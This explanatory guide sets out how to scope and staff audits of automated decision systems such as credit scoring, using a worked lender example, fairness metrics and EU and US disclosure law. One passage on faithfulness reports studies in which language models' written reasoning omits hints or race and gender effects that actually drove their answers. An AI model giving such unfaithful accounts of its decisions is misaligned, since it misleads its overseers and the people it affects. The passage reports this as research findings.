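# Auditing high-stakes automated decisions: scope, staffing and the information outside experts need

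## What an audit of an automated decision system is

An automated decision system consists of software that makes a decision about a person, or produces a score or recommendation used to make one, and the rules and people around that software. Banks use these systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to sift job applicants, public agencies to award or withdraw benefits, hospitals to allocate care, and parole boards to judge who can safely leave prison. A decision is high-stakes when it seriously affects a person's money, work, health, liberty or access to services. An audit of such a system uses evidence to compare it systematically with stated criteria, and produces findings.

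An audit can cover simple software as well as advanced software. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* cites a Dutch government audit framework that covers both decision trees used to set the amount or duration of a benefit payment and neural networks that recognise faces.

The developer builds the system, and the deployer uses it to decide about people. One company may be both. When they are separate, each usually holds only part of the information an auditor needs. The developer knows how it trained the model, and the deployer has the record of whom it refused. The European Union's AI Act uses the word "provider" for the developer. Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company is also a provider if it has others build a system and markets it under its own name.

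A hypothetical lender receives 20,000 loan applications a year and uses software to score each applicant. It approves everyone who scores above 60, refuses everyone who scores below 40, and has loan officers decide the rest. The lender's automated decision system consists of the scoring model, the two cut-offs and the loan officers, since changing any of them can change who gets a loan.

### What makes an examination an audit

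Auditing came to software from older fields, mainly accounting. English law first required financial audits in the mid-nineteenth century, to protect shareholders from misconduct by company directors. According to the German Marshall Fund, auditors then had no organised profession, uniform standards or established training. AI auditing is in a similar state. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts it with the highly structured audits of the aerospace industry and notes that work called an "AI audit" often lacks independent oversight.

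Definitions nevertheless overlap a good deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which concerns the companies that build the most capable models, defines an audit as a "systematic, evidence-based process". A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The same paper uses "assessment" for any effort to determine a system's properties, however informal. *Impact Matters!* (2026) adds two elements to its definition of an audit, independence and the aim of accountability. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, also include independence in their definition, but like *Impact Matters!* they accept audits by a company's own staff. Requiring independence is consistent with accepting internal audits only if independence comes in degrees,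 and the minimum is that auditors did not build the system they examine.

An auditor needs criteria to turn a test result into a finding. For the lender, one criterion might set the largest acceptable difference between two groups' approval rates, and another might require officers to record a reason for every refusal. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends that evaluators define the acceptable range of results before they run a test. An auditor who chooses the threshold afterwards can always find one that the system passes.

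Who sets an audit's criteria also matters. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme. These assessments measure the company against its own goals, and the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle found that success in them had little to do with good privacy practice. The German Marshall Fund repeats the example of Google, which submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which it had lost several court rulings, some of which suggested violations of federal wiretapping law.

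An audit ends with a report. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the report should give the audit's scope, the auditor's conclusions and reasoning, how much confidence the conclusions deserve, the conditions under which they hold, and recommended fixes.

Several other exercises resemble an audit, and Bogen observes that people often use the terms interchangeably. An impact assessment is mainly a forecast of the harms a system might cause, made before it goes into use. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that proposals for such assessments typically leave the work to the organisation itself. Canada's federal government requires one at the start of the design phase and a second before the system goes into production, to confirm that the answers still match what the developers built. At the lender, an impact assessment might identify a risk that refusing everyone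 who scores below 40 would shut out people with short credit histories, while an auditor would count how many of them the rule had shut out.

A model evaluation tests only the model. The evaluator might run the lender's scoring model on past applicants and measure how well the scores predict repayment, but would not examine the officers' decisions or the choice of 40 and 60 as cut-offs. Many audits include a model evaluation, but an evaluation does not become an audit just because outsiders take part. METR, a research organisation, has run evaluations in partnership with leading AI developers and, Bogen reports, has cautioned against treating this work as meaningful oversight.

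A certificate is a statement that a system meets a standard. It may rest on an audit or only on the company's word. With the CE marking in the AI Act, for example, the provider itself indicates that its system conforms to the law. Companies can also cite an audit as if it were a certificate. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit by an outside firm. Critics questioned the auditors' independence and the scope of their work, and members of the public had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to read the result. The German Marshall Fund uses the case to illustrate "audit-washing", in which a weak audit gives false assurance.

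### Three kinds of audit

Audits differ in the auditor's relationship to the company. In an internal audit, the company's own staff examine a system they did not build. They can work before launch and with full access, but Verma and colleagues point out that companies rarely share the results with outsiders. In a contracted external audit, the company hires an outside firm. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the contract typically sets the scope and the level of engagement.

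In an independent investigation, outsiders such as researchers, journalists or regulators examine a system without having a contract with the company. In a well-known example, the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and reported racial bias in its scores. Researchers and journalists choose their own targets and methods, but according to *AI auditing* (2024), they typically struggle to get the information a thorough investigation needs.

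The names for these kinds of audit are not settled, and the same word can have opposite meanings. *AI auditing* calls a hired outside firm an "internal" auditor because it has a contract with the company it examines. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) numbers the parties instead. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes an older convention, in which a third party is an ostensibly independent body that comes in specifically to conduct the audit, and work by journalists and academics does not count as an audit.

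| Source | The company's own staff | An outside firm that the company hires | Outsiders with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | internal | external | third-party |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| *AI auditing* | internal | internal | external |
| *Outsider Oversight* | first-party | third-party | not conventionally an audit |

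Laws often follow the usage in the last row. The AI Act describes the work of outside assessment bodies as "third-party", although the provider may choose the body. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to be audited by "independent auditors" who are under contract to them, and New York City's law on automated hiring tools likewise has employers commission an "independent" audit. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) explains that "third-party assessment" in current US proposals covers a variety of related practices by outside parties. Readers therefore cannot tell from the label alone who chose or paid the auditor.

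### The lender's figures

Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two groups, and an auditor counts the final decisions for a year, whether made by a cut-off or an officer.

| | Applicants | Approvals | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% |
| Group B | 5,000 | 2,400 | 48% |
| Total | 20,000 | 11,400 | 57% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable result. It is 60% for group A (9,000 / 15,000) and 48% for group B (2,400 / 5,000). The parity gap is the difference between the two rates, 12 percentage points. At group A's rate, group B would have had 3,000 loans approved a year, 600 more than it did. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. For group B it is 48 / 60 = 0.80.

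The gap between two groups' selection rates and the ratio of those rates can give quite different impressions. Selection rates of 90% and 78% are 12 points apart, with an impact ratio of about 0.87. Rates of 15% and 3% have the same gap but a ratio of 0.20, so one group is selected five times as often as the other. An auditor who reports only one measure leaves out information the reader needs.

A common rule of thumb treats an impact ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign. The lender's ratio is exactly 0.80, and one fewer approval in group B would lower it to 0.7997 without any substantive change in the lender's decisions. Bogen gives 0.8 as an example of a threshold that may not be meaningful and can create artificial confidence. A ratio above or below 0.80 also does not establish whether the lender discriminates, since the groups may differ in income or debt, and a lender can treat people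 unfairly without changing the totals much.

Selection rates also leave open whether the decisions were correct. If a "positive" is an approval, a false positive is an approved applicant who fails to repay, and a false negative is a refused applicant who would have repaid. The lender loses money on the first, while the second costs a creditworthy person a loan. (Some credit models predict default, in which case the labels swap, so an audit report has to define them.) A confusion matrix is the table that counts both kinds of error alongside the correct decisions. Here is one for 1,000 of the lender's applicants, on the assumption that the auditor somehow knows how each would have behaved as a borrower:

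| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 520 (true positives) | 50 (false positives) | 570 |
| Refused | 280 (false negatives) | 150 (true negatives) | 430 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of applicants who would default that the lender approved, 50 / 200 = 25%. The false negative rate is the share of creditworthy applicants that it refused, 280 / 800 = 35%. The lender decided correctly in 670 cases, an accuracy of 67%. Approving everybody would have given an accuracy of 80%, so accuracy alone is a poor criterion. With a separate matrix for each group, the auditor can check whether the lender refuses creditworthy applicants in group B more often than those in group A.

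The lender's records fill only the top row. Refused applicants received no loan, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid it, and the auditor has to estimate the bottom row from other evidence.

### The EU AI Act

The lender's system would fall into the high-risk category of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024. Part of that category is Annex III, a list of eight areas that include biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and essential services. The Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, a German regulator's guide, sets out all eight and an exception for systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Essential services cover public benefits and, as Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the wording, systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", apart from those that detect financial fraud. The rest of the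 category is AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Providers of high-risk systems must show that they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data and documentation. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers in seven of the eight Annex III areas, including credit scoring, assess themselves through "internal control", with no outside body. In the eighth, biometrics, they may need a notified body, an outside assessor that national authorities have approved. None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms the new dates. Systems already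 in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A lender that builds a new scoring model and puts it into service in 2028 will thus have to assess the model itself, but Article 43 will not require an outside auditor.

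## What affected people are told, and why an expert cannot audit from it

The lender refuses 8,600 applicants a year, 6,000 in group A and 2,600 in group B. US and EU law both entitle them to some information about why. A user-level explanation is what a company tells an affected person about a decision, such as the main reasons for a refusal. It can help that person understand the decision, correct a mistake or appeal. An auditor asks about the system as a whole, and couldn't answer most of those questions even with every explanation the lender sent.

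### Disclosure rights

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants a statement of reasons. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Act. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official interpretation of the notice rule, gives a lender 30 days from a complete application to report its decision. The lender must disclose the principal reasons, and they must accurately describe factors it scored, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor such as "age of automobile" relates to credit. Under the rule itself, a lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

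The duty is narrow in other ways. The interpretation does not require a specific number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender also does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". If an application scores in a middle band and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and that person's assessment. At the example lender, this applies when an officer refuses an applicant who scored between 40 and 60.

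In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its guidance on refusal notices for decisions that use AI or complex credit models, according to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*. The duty to give reasons remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) describes a rule, effective 21 July, that left this duty in place but removed the regulation's support for disparate-impact liability, under which a lender can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a protected group even without intending to. An auditor who finds a 12-point gap therefore has less federal regulation to measure it against. The rule may not last, as the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration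 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects is based solely on automated processing. The leading case on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing.

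An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had failed to explain itself. The court that later handled enforcement appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to tell the customer. The expert said it had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answers, the expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

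The expert's list resembles an auditor's request for evidence, but the Court of Justice's judgment concerns what a layperson can understand and use. The court held that the customer has a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this requirement. The national court could accept a statement of how much a change in her data would have changed the result. If the national court confirms that the result the agency disclosed differed from the actual profile, the agency must also explain why.

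Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets excused it from disclosing more. Under the judgment, a company that makes this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides case by case how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access when it would put a trade secret at risk.

For the example lender, the GDPR right clearly covers people whom the software refuses for scoring below 40. It is less certain that the right covers people refused by officers. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), the same court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. How far that reasoning extends to the middle band would depend on how heavily the officers rely on the score.

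Article 86 of the AI Act avoids part of this difficulty because it applies to decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, whether or not a person is involved. If the affected person considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision (wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). According to an AlgoSoc analysis, the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right.

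It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3 were postponed. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86*, so on a literal reading it already applies. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

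Businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions must comply with the rules California has adopted from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). They must notify people before using the technology, let them opt out, subject to exceptions, and give them information about its use on request (Mayer Brown, 2026). That information includes the technology's purpose and its logic, which may include "the parameters that generated the outputs" and the person's own output, as quoted in Mondaq's *New California Regulations Regarding Employer Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology*. According to the National Law Review, it also includes the output's role in the final decision and any human review, and the business has 45 days to respond, with a possible extension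 of another 45. Much of this may not apply to lenders, because California's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

### How the common explanations work

Explanations usually take the form of main reasons, feature attributions or counterfactuals. To produce main reasons, a lender compares an applicant's result on each factor with a benchmark and reports the largest shortfalls. The CFPB's interpretation accepts two benchmarks: the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, and the average for all applicants. Suppose the lender's model is a simple points table, the passing mark is 40, and an applicant scores 34.

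| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, applicants just above 40 | Average, all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 12 | 19 |
| Existing debt | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Time at address | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 41 | 58 |

This person's largest shortfalls are existing debt (5 points) and length of credit history (3) when compared with applicants just above the mark, but length of credit history (10) and income (9) when compared with all applicants. A lender that reports two reasons could therefore send this person either of two accurate notices, each produced by an accepted method.

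A feature attribution assigns each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and a baseline. With a points table, this takes only subtraction. In many machine-learning models, though, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the method must divide up their joint effect. Shapley values, which come from game theory, are a common way to do this. The software starts from the baseline and switches the factors to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change it caused.

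Suppose another applicant is average in everything except income and credit history, and that the model gives these scores:

| Income | Credit history | Score |
|---|---|---|
| average | average | 58 |
| applicant's | average | 50 |
| average | applicant's | 52 |
| applicant's | applicant's | 34 |

If the software switches income first, income lowers the score by 8 points and credit history then lowers it by 16. If it switches credit history first, credit history lowers the score by 6 and income then lowers it by 18. The Shapley value for income is the average of −8 and −18, or −13. For credit history it is the average of −16 and −6, or −11. The two values add up to the 24-point drop from 58 to 34. Ten factors would have 3,628,800 possible orders, so for large models the software usually estimates the averages from a sample. The values also depend on the baseline, so comparing the applicant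 with approved applicants instead of average ones would give different numbers.

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have produced a different result, in the form "you would have been approved if ...". The software searches for the record closest to the applicant's that crosses the cut-off, usually without altering anything the person cannot change, such as age. For the applicant in the second table, an average credit history would have raised the score to 50, and an average income would have raised it to 52. Either change would have sent the application to a loan officer, but neither alone would have brought automatic approval, which requires a score above 60. Many counterfactuals can be true at once, and the lender chooses which to report.

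These forms suit different purposes. Main reasons are short and can expose a mistake. For example, someone with 15 years of credit history who is given the reason "length of credit history" has cause to ask what the lender has on file. Attributions show how much each factor mattered, which helps people appealing a decision, or their advisers, choose which factor to dispute. Counterfactuals are the most useful form for someone who plans to reapply, but making the changes they describe doesn't guarantee approval, because the lender may have changed its model or cut-offs by then.

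### What the lender's notices leave out

The lender's 8,600 refusal notices could all be accurate and still not reveal the 12-point gap between the two groups' approval rates. A notice tells an applicant in group B, for example, that a short credit history lowered their score. Someone who collected every notice and knew each recipient's group would find that group B received about 30% of them. To calculate the approval rates, that person would also need the total number of applicants in each group, which the notices can't provide because approved applicants don't receive them.

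An expert cannot work out the error rates from the notices either. In the earlier confusion matrix, 280 of the 430 refused applicants would have repaid. If the same share holds for the whole year, 5,600 of the 8,600 people refused would have repaid. They receive the same kinds of reasons as the 3,000 who would have defaulted, because the reasons describe how the model reached the score, whether or not the score was right.

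A lender can also give an accurate reason for a refusal that was based on faulty data. Suppose that after two banks merge, a data supplier wrongly resets the length of credit history to zero for one bank's customers. "Length of credit history" is then the true reason for many refusals, because the model did score a history of zero. One customer might notice the error and have it corrected, but would not learn how many others it had affected. If a different fault erased people's debts from their records, the lender would mistakenly approve some of those people, who would have no refusal to question.

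A badly chosen target, the outcome a model learns to predict, is even harder for an applicant to detect. Suppose the lender wants to know whether borrowers will repay, but trained its model to predict whether they would ever pay late because it had plenty of data on late payments. People with irregular wages may often pay a week late and still repay in full. Their notices would give "irregular income" as a reason, a Shapley calculation would measure its effect on the score, and a counterfactual would show that a steady wage would have changed the result. All three would be correct, but they take the model's output as given, so none of them tests whether the model predicts the right outcome.

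| Audit question | Can an individual explanation answer it? | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which factors lowered this person's score? | Yes, if the explanation is accurate | The model and the person's record |
| Is this person's record correct? | Partly, if the person sees the recorded values | The record and its original source |
| Does the lender approve one group less often? | No | All decisions, with each applicant's group |
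| How often does it refuse people who would repay? | No | Repayment records, plus estimates for refused applicants |
| Do data faults affect many applicants? | No, though one notice may raise a suspicion | A sample of records checked against their sources |
| Does the model predict the right outcome? | No | The definition of the target and the training data |
| Are 40 and 60 sensible cut-offs? | No, though a counterfactual may reveal them | Approvals and losses at other cut-offs |
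| Do loan officers treat similar applicants alike? | No | Many officers' decisions on comparable cases |

### Whether explanations are accurate

The lender's notices were assumed to be accurate. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. Readers cannot judge faithfulness by how convincing or odd an explanation sounds.

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared several popular attribution methods and found that they often disagreed about which factors mattered most to the same decision. The data scientists they interviewed had no principled way to choose between the methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for sufficiently complex models, a class of methods that includes Shapley values can fail to do better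 than random guessing at inferring how the model would respond if a factor changed. The theorem does not imply that every attribution fails, but it gives an auditor who wants to know how the model responds to a change a strong reason to make the change and observe the result.

Language models can explain their answers fluently, which makes it harder to judge whether the explanations are faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. These percentages are dated, since newer models have replaced both.

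Other tests produce much lower rates of unfaithfulness. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is larger than another and then the reverse. Some models argued for "yes" both times. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. That test catches only reasons that lead to contradictory answers, so it can miss cases where a model answers consistently but omits the factor that decided the case.

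Studies have found that the reasons models give for high-stakes decisions can omit factors that affected them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had language models screen job applicants whose details indicated different races and genders. When the models were given realistic information about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates, but the models' written reasoning did not mention any such preference. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, extended the search to loan approval and university admissions. Their software changed one characteristic at a time across many applications, then checked whether the model's decisions shifted without its reasons mentioning that characteristic. It found effects of race and gender, and of characteristics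 the researchers had not specified in advance, such as whether the applicant wrote formally. Both studies found these effects by comparing many decisions, and someone reading the reasons for any one of them would have seen nothing wrong.

Whoever produces an explanation can also make it misleading, so an auditor should test a company's explanations against the model and the records.

### The case for explanations

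Explanations have advantages that audits lack. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions without knowing the reasons for them. An audit may take place once a year or never, and it may find that a system performs well on average, which does not help an applicant whose file contains another person's debts. An explanation reaches that applicant while there is still time to appeal. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, which involved no auditor, a customer who had been refused a €10 contract pursued her right to an explanation, and the proceedings revealed an apparent contradiction between the score the agency had disclosed and the one it had used.

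Combining the information given to many people can also reveal a pattern. In the 2018 OpenSCHUFA campaign, people in Germany requested their files from the credit agency SCHUFA and donated them to two civil society groups, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation. Journalists at *Der Spiegel* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed more than 2,000 files and found people whom SCHUFA rated as risky although it held nothing negative about them. The volunteers were not a representative sample, so the journalists could show that such cases existed but not how common they were among the public.

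Complaints can also prompt an investigation by a regulator with better access to records. In 2019 customers complained publicly that the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the bank's records on nearly 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised how the bank had explained its decisions to customers.

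## Deciding what the audit covers

The New York regulator that investigated the Apple Card began with a specific complaint about one product. An auditor who starts without one must choose one of the organisation's systems and then decide which parts of it to examine. These choices limit the rest of the audit, because the auditor will request only the records and interviews needed to examine those parts.

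### Listing and ranking the systems

Deciding what to audit starts with a list of every system the organisation uses to make or inform decisions about people. California law required the state's Department of Technology to compile such an inventory by September 2024, according to CalMatters' *AB 1018*. It had to include high-risk systems that any state agency had proposed or was using, developing or buying. For each system, a useful entry records what it decides, who built it, who is responsible for it, what data it takes in and how many people it affects. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) point out in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that a UK transparency standard already calls for public bodies to publish much of this information.

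Staff who list an organisation's automated tools may leave out those they don't think of as AI. Legal definitions can encourage this. The definition in AB 1018, a California bill, excluded calculators, databases and spreadsheets, but a lender could use a points table in a spreadsheet to refuse people loans. An auditor can check the list by asking what produced each refusal letter, account closure and court claim the organisation issued last year.

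The auditor then ranks the systems by how badly a wrong decision would hurt someone, how many people the system affects, and how hard a wrong decision is to reverse. Suppose the lender has four systems and the auditor scores each from 1 to 3 on these factors. On the number of people affected, a score of 1 means fewer than 1,000 a year and a score of 3 means more than 100,000.

| System | People a year | Severity | Number affected | Difficulty of reversal | Product |
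|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores loan applications | 20,000 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Picks which borrowers in arrears to sue | 400 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Picks who receives loan offers by post | 150,000 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Holds applications for an identity check | 600 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Loan scoring ranks first by a narrow margin. If the auditor had given it 2 for severity, its product would have been 8, and the system that picks whom to sue would have ranked above it. Since one debatable point can change the order, the auditor should record the reason for each score. Multiplying the scores also means that a system that does grave and lasting harm can rank low because it affects few people. The lender could reasonably decide to audit any system that scores 3 for both severity and difficulty of reversal, however few people it affects.

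### Drawing the boundary

The next step is to decide where the chosen system begins and ends. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* distinguishes six elements that an auditor might include: the input data, the model, its output, the interface people use, the setting where the organisation deploys the model, and the wider world of suppliers and affected people. Faults can arise where these elements meet. A credit agency might send monthly incomes to a model that expects annual ones, or loan officers might misread a score. Two AI systems can also interact badly, for example if the scoring model relies on a language model's mistaken summary of bank statements.

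Auditors often test only the model. Rismani and colleagues (2025), cited in the review, found that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The table below lists each stage of the lender's system, from its purpose to its monitoring, with an invented fault that an auditor would miss by testing only the model.

| Link | A fault outside the reach of a model-only audit |
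|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer designed the score for raising existing customers' credit limits, and the lender uses it on new applicants |
| Target variable | The model predicts default within 12 months, but the loans run for five years |
| Data | The online form records a couple's joint income, while branch staff enter only one partner's |
| Model | The auditor tests the newest version, but some branches still run the previous one |
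| Thresholds | The lender set the cut-off at 40 when it was short of funds and never reviewed it |
| Loan officer | Officers approve one group less often than another at the same scores |
| Notice | A template error prints the reasons in the wrong order, so letters omit the main one |
| Appeal | Staff run the same record through the same model again and report the same result |
| Monitoring | The lender tracks defaults but never estimates how many refused applicants would have repaid |

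The fault at the loan-officer link could account for the lender's entire 12-point gap in approval rates. Suppose the model places the same share of each group in each band of scores:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60, approved automatically | 6,000 (40%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| 40 to 60, sent to an officer | 6,000 (40%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| Below 40, refused automatically | 3,000 (20%) | 1,000 (20%) |
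| Officers' approvals in the middle band | 3,000 (50% of the band) | 400 (20% of the band) |
| All approvals | 9,000 (60%) | 2,400 (48%) |

The totals match the lender's figures for the year. An auditor who examined only the model and its cut-offs would find that it automatically approves 40% of each group and refuses 20% of each, an impact ratio of 1.00. All the difference between the groups comes from the officers' decisions. The officers may have a legitimate reason, such as documents that are not given to the model, but the auditor cannot ask about it if the officers are out of scope.

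### Who chose the objective

A model can also do what its developer intended and still cause harm. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for a programme of extra care. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and those with the highest scores qualified. It did not take race as an input.

The researchers compared the scores with patients' medical records. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. This happened because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated that as a measure of how much care the patient needed. As Ragnedda and Ruiu recount, the health system had historically spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so the algorithm gave them lower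 scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have found this fault. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the second has more trouble getting appointments, so next year the first patient's care costs $10,000 and the second's costs $7,000. A model that predicts exactly those amounts has made no error, but if the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000, it helps the first patient and turns away the second. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would pass the model, even after checking each racial group separately. To find the fault, the auditor has to compare the scores with a measure of illness. That requires medical records, and an auditor asked only to verify the cost predictions would have had no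 reason to request them.

Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that audits must examine who set the objective, because an audit that begins after an institution has made that choice may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation". They want auditors to ask which alternatives the institution considered, what would happen without automation, and why any proxy, such as cost, represents the underlying goal. They also want auditors to ask who controls the data and the model, who gains from the system, who is harmed by its errors, and whether people can contest its decisions. In their view this requires no new agency, since organisations could add these questions to their existing impact assessments and procurement reviews.

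One counterargument is that an auditor needs criteria set by someone else. Aerospace audits, which *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* uses as a benchmark, follow a standard or a certification framework. A financial auditor checks a tobacco company's accounts against accounting rules and doesn't judge whether the company should sell tobacco. If each auditor judged whether an objective was legitimate, two competent auditors could examine the same evidence and reach opposite findings. Neither would have any authority to choose the policy, and a company could hire the one whose politics suited it.

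The reply is weaker in the health-care case than it first appears. The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients who needed more care, and an auditor could have accepted that purpose and tested whether cost was a good proxy for need. This test requires medical knowledge but no view on what health policy should be. Similarly, an auditor can establish as a matter of fact whether the lender recorded who chose its target and what alternatives they rejected.

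Auditing is harder when the system serves its stated purpose but people object to that purpose. If the lender openly aims to maximise profit and its model predicts profit well, the auditor can report who loses loans as a result, but legislators, regulators or courts should decide whether the lender may pursue profit in that way. Letting the company choose the criteria doesn't solve the problem, as the Federal Trade Commission's privacy assessments showed.

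### Writing the questions and criteria

Once the boundary is settled, the auditor writes down the questions and the standard for answering each one, before seeing any results. "Is the system fair?" is too vague, because almost any result could support either answer. For the lender, the auditor might write:

| Question | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Do officers treat the two groups alike? | At the same score, the groups' approval rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points |
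| Does the target suit the purpose? | Applicants with better scores are more likely to repay the whole loan, in both groups |
| Are the records correct? | Recorded income matches the supporting documents in at least 97% of sampled files |
| Does the appeal work? | An officer who did not make the first decision reviews each appeal within 30 days |

The auditor should state where each number comes from, such as a law, an industry standard or the lender's own policy. Readers can then give less weight to a criterion that the lender wrote for itself. The auditor should also decide in advance what to do if evidence is missing. For example, if the lender cannot find the documents for a fifth of the sampled files, the plan might require the auditor to report that the accuracy of the records could not be determined, instead of calculating a rate from the remaining files.

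An audit's evidence must also match the scope of its question. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* criticises a paper that is presented as an audit of systems that classify melanoma but measures only the model, using figures such as sensitivity (the share of actual cancers the model detects). A model with high sensitivity may still be of little use in a clinic where doctors ignore its warnings.

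If the auditor gives a dated copy of the plan to someone outside the audit team, later changes will be visible. The auditor may still pursue something unexpected, such as a branch that refuses nearly everyone. The report should then say that this finding emerged during the work, because an auditor who looks at enough branches will find an odd one by chance.

### How laws decide what is covered

Some systems must go on the list because a law regulates them. Laws differ in which systems they cover, and in the United States several of these rules on coverage changed in 2026.

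| Law | Decisions covered | Role the software must play | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Uses on a list, including credit scoring | The system is intended for a listed use and poses a significant risk | High-risk duties for listed uses start in December 2027 |
| California privacy rules | Lending, housing, education, employment, health care | It decides without adequate human involvement | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
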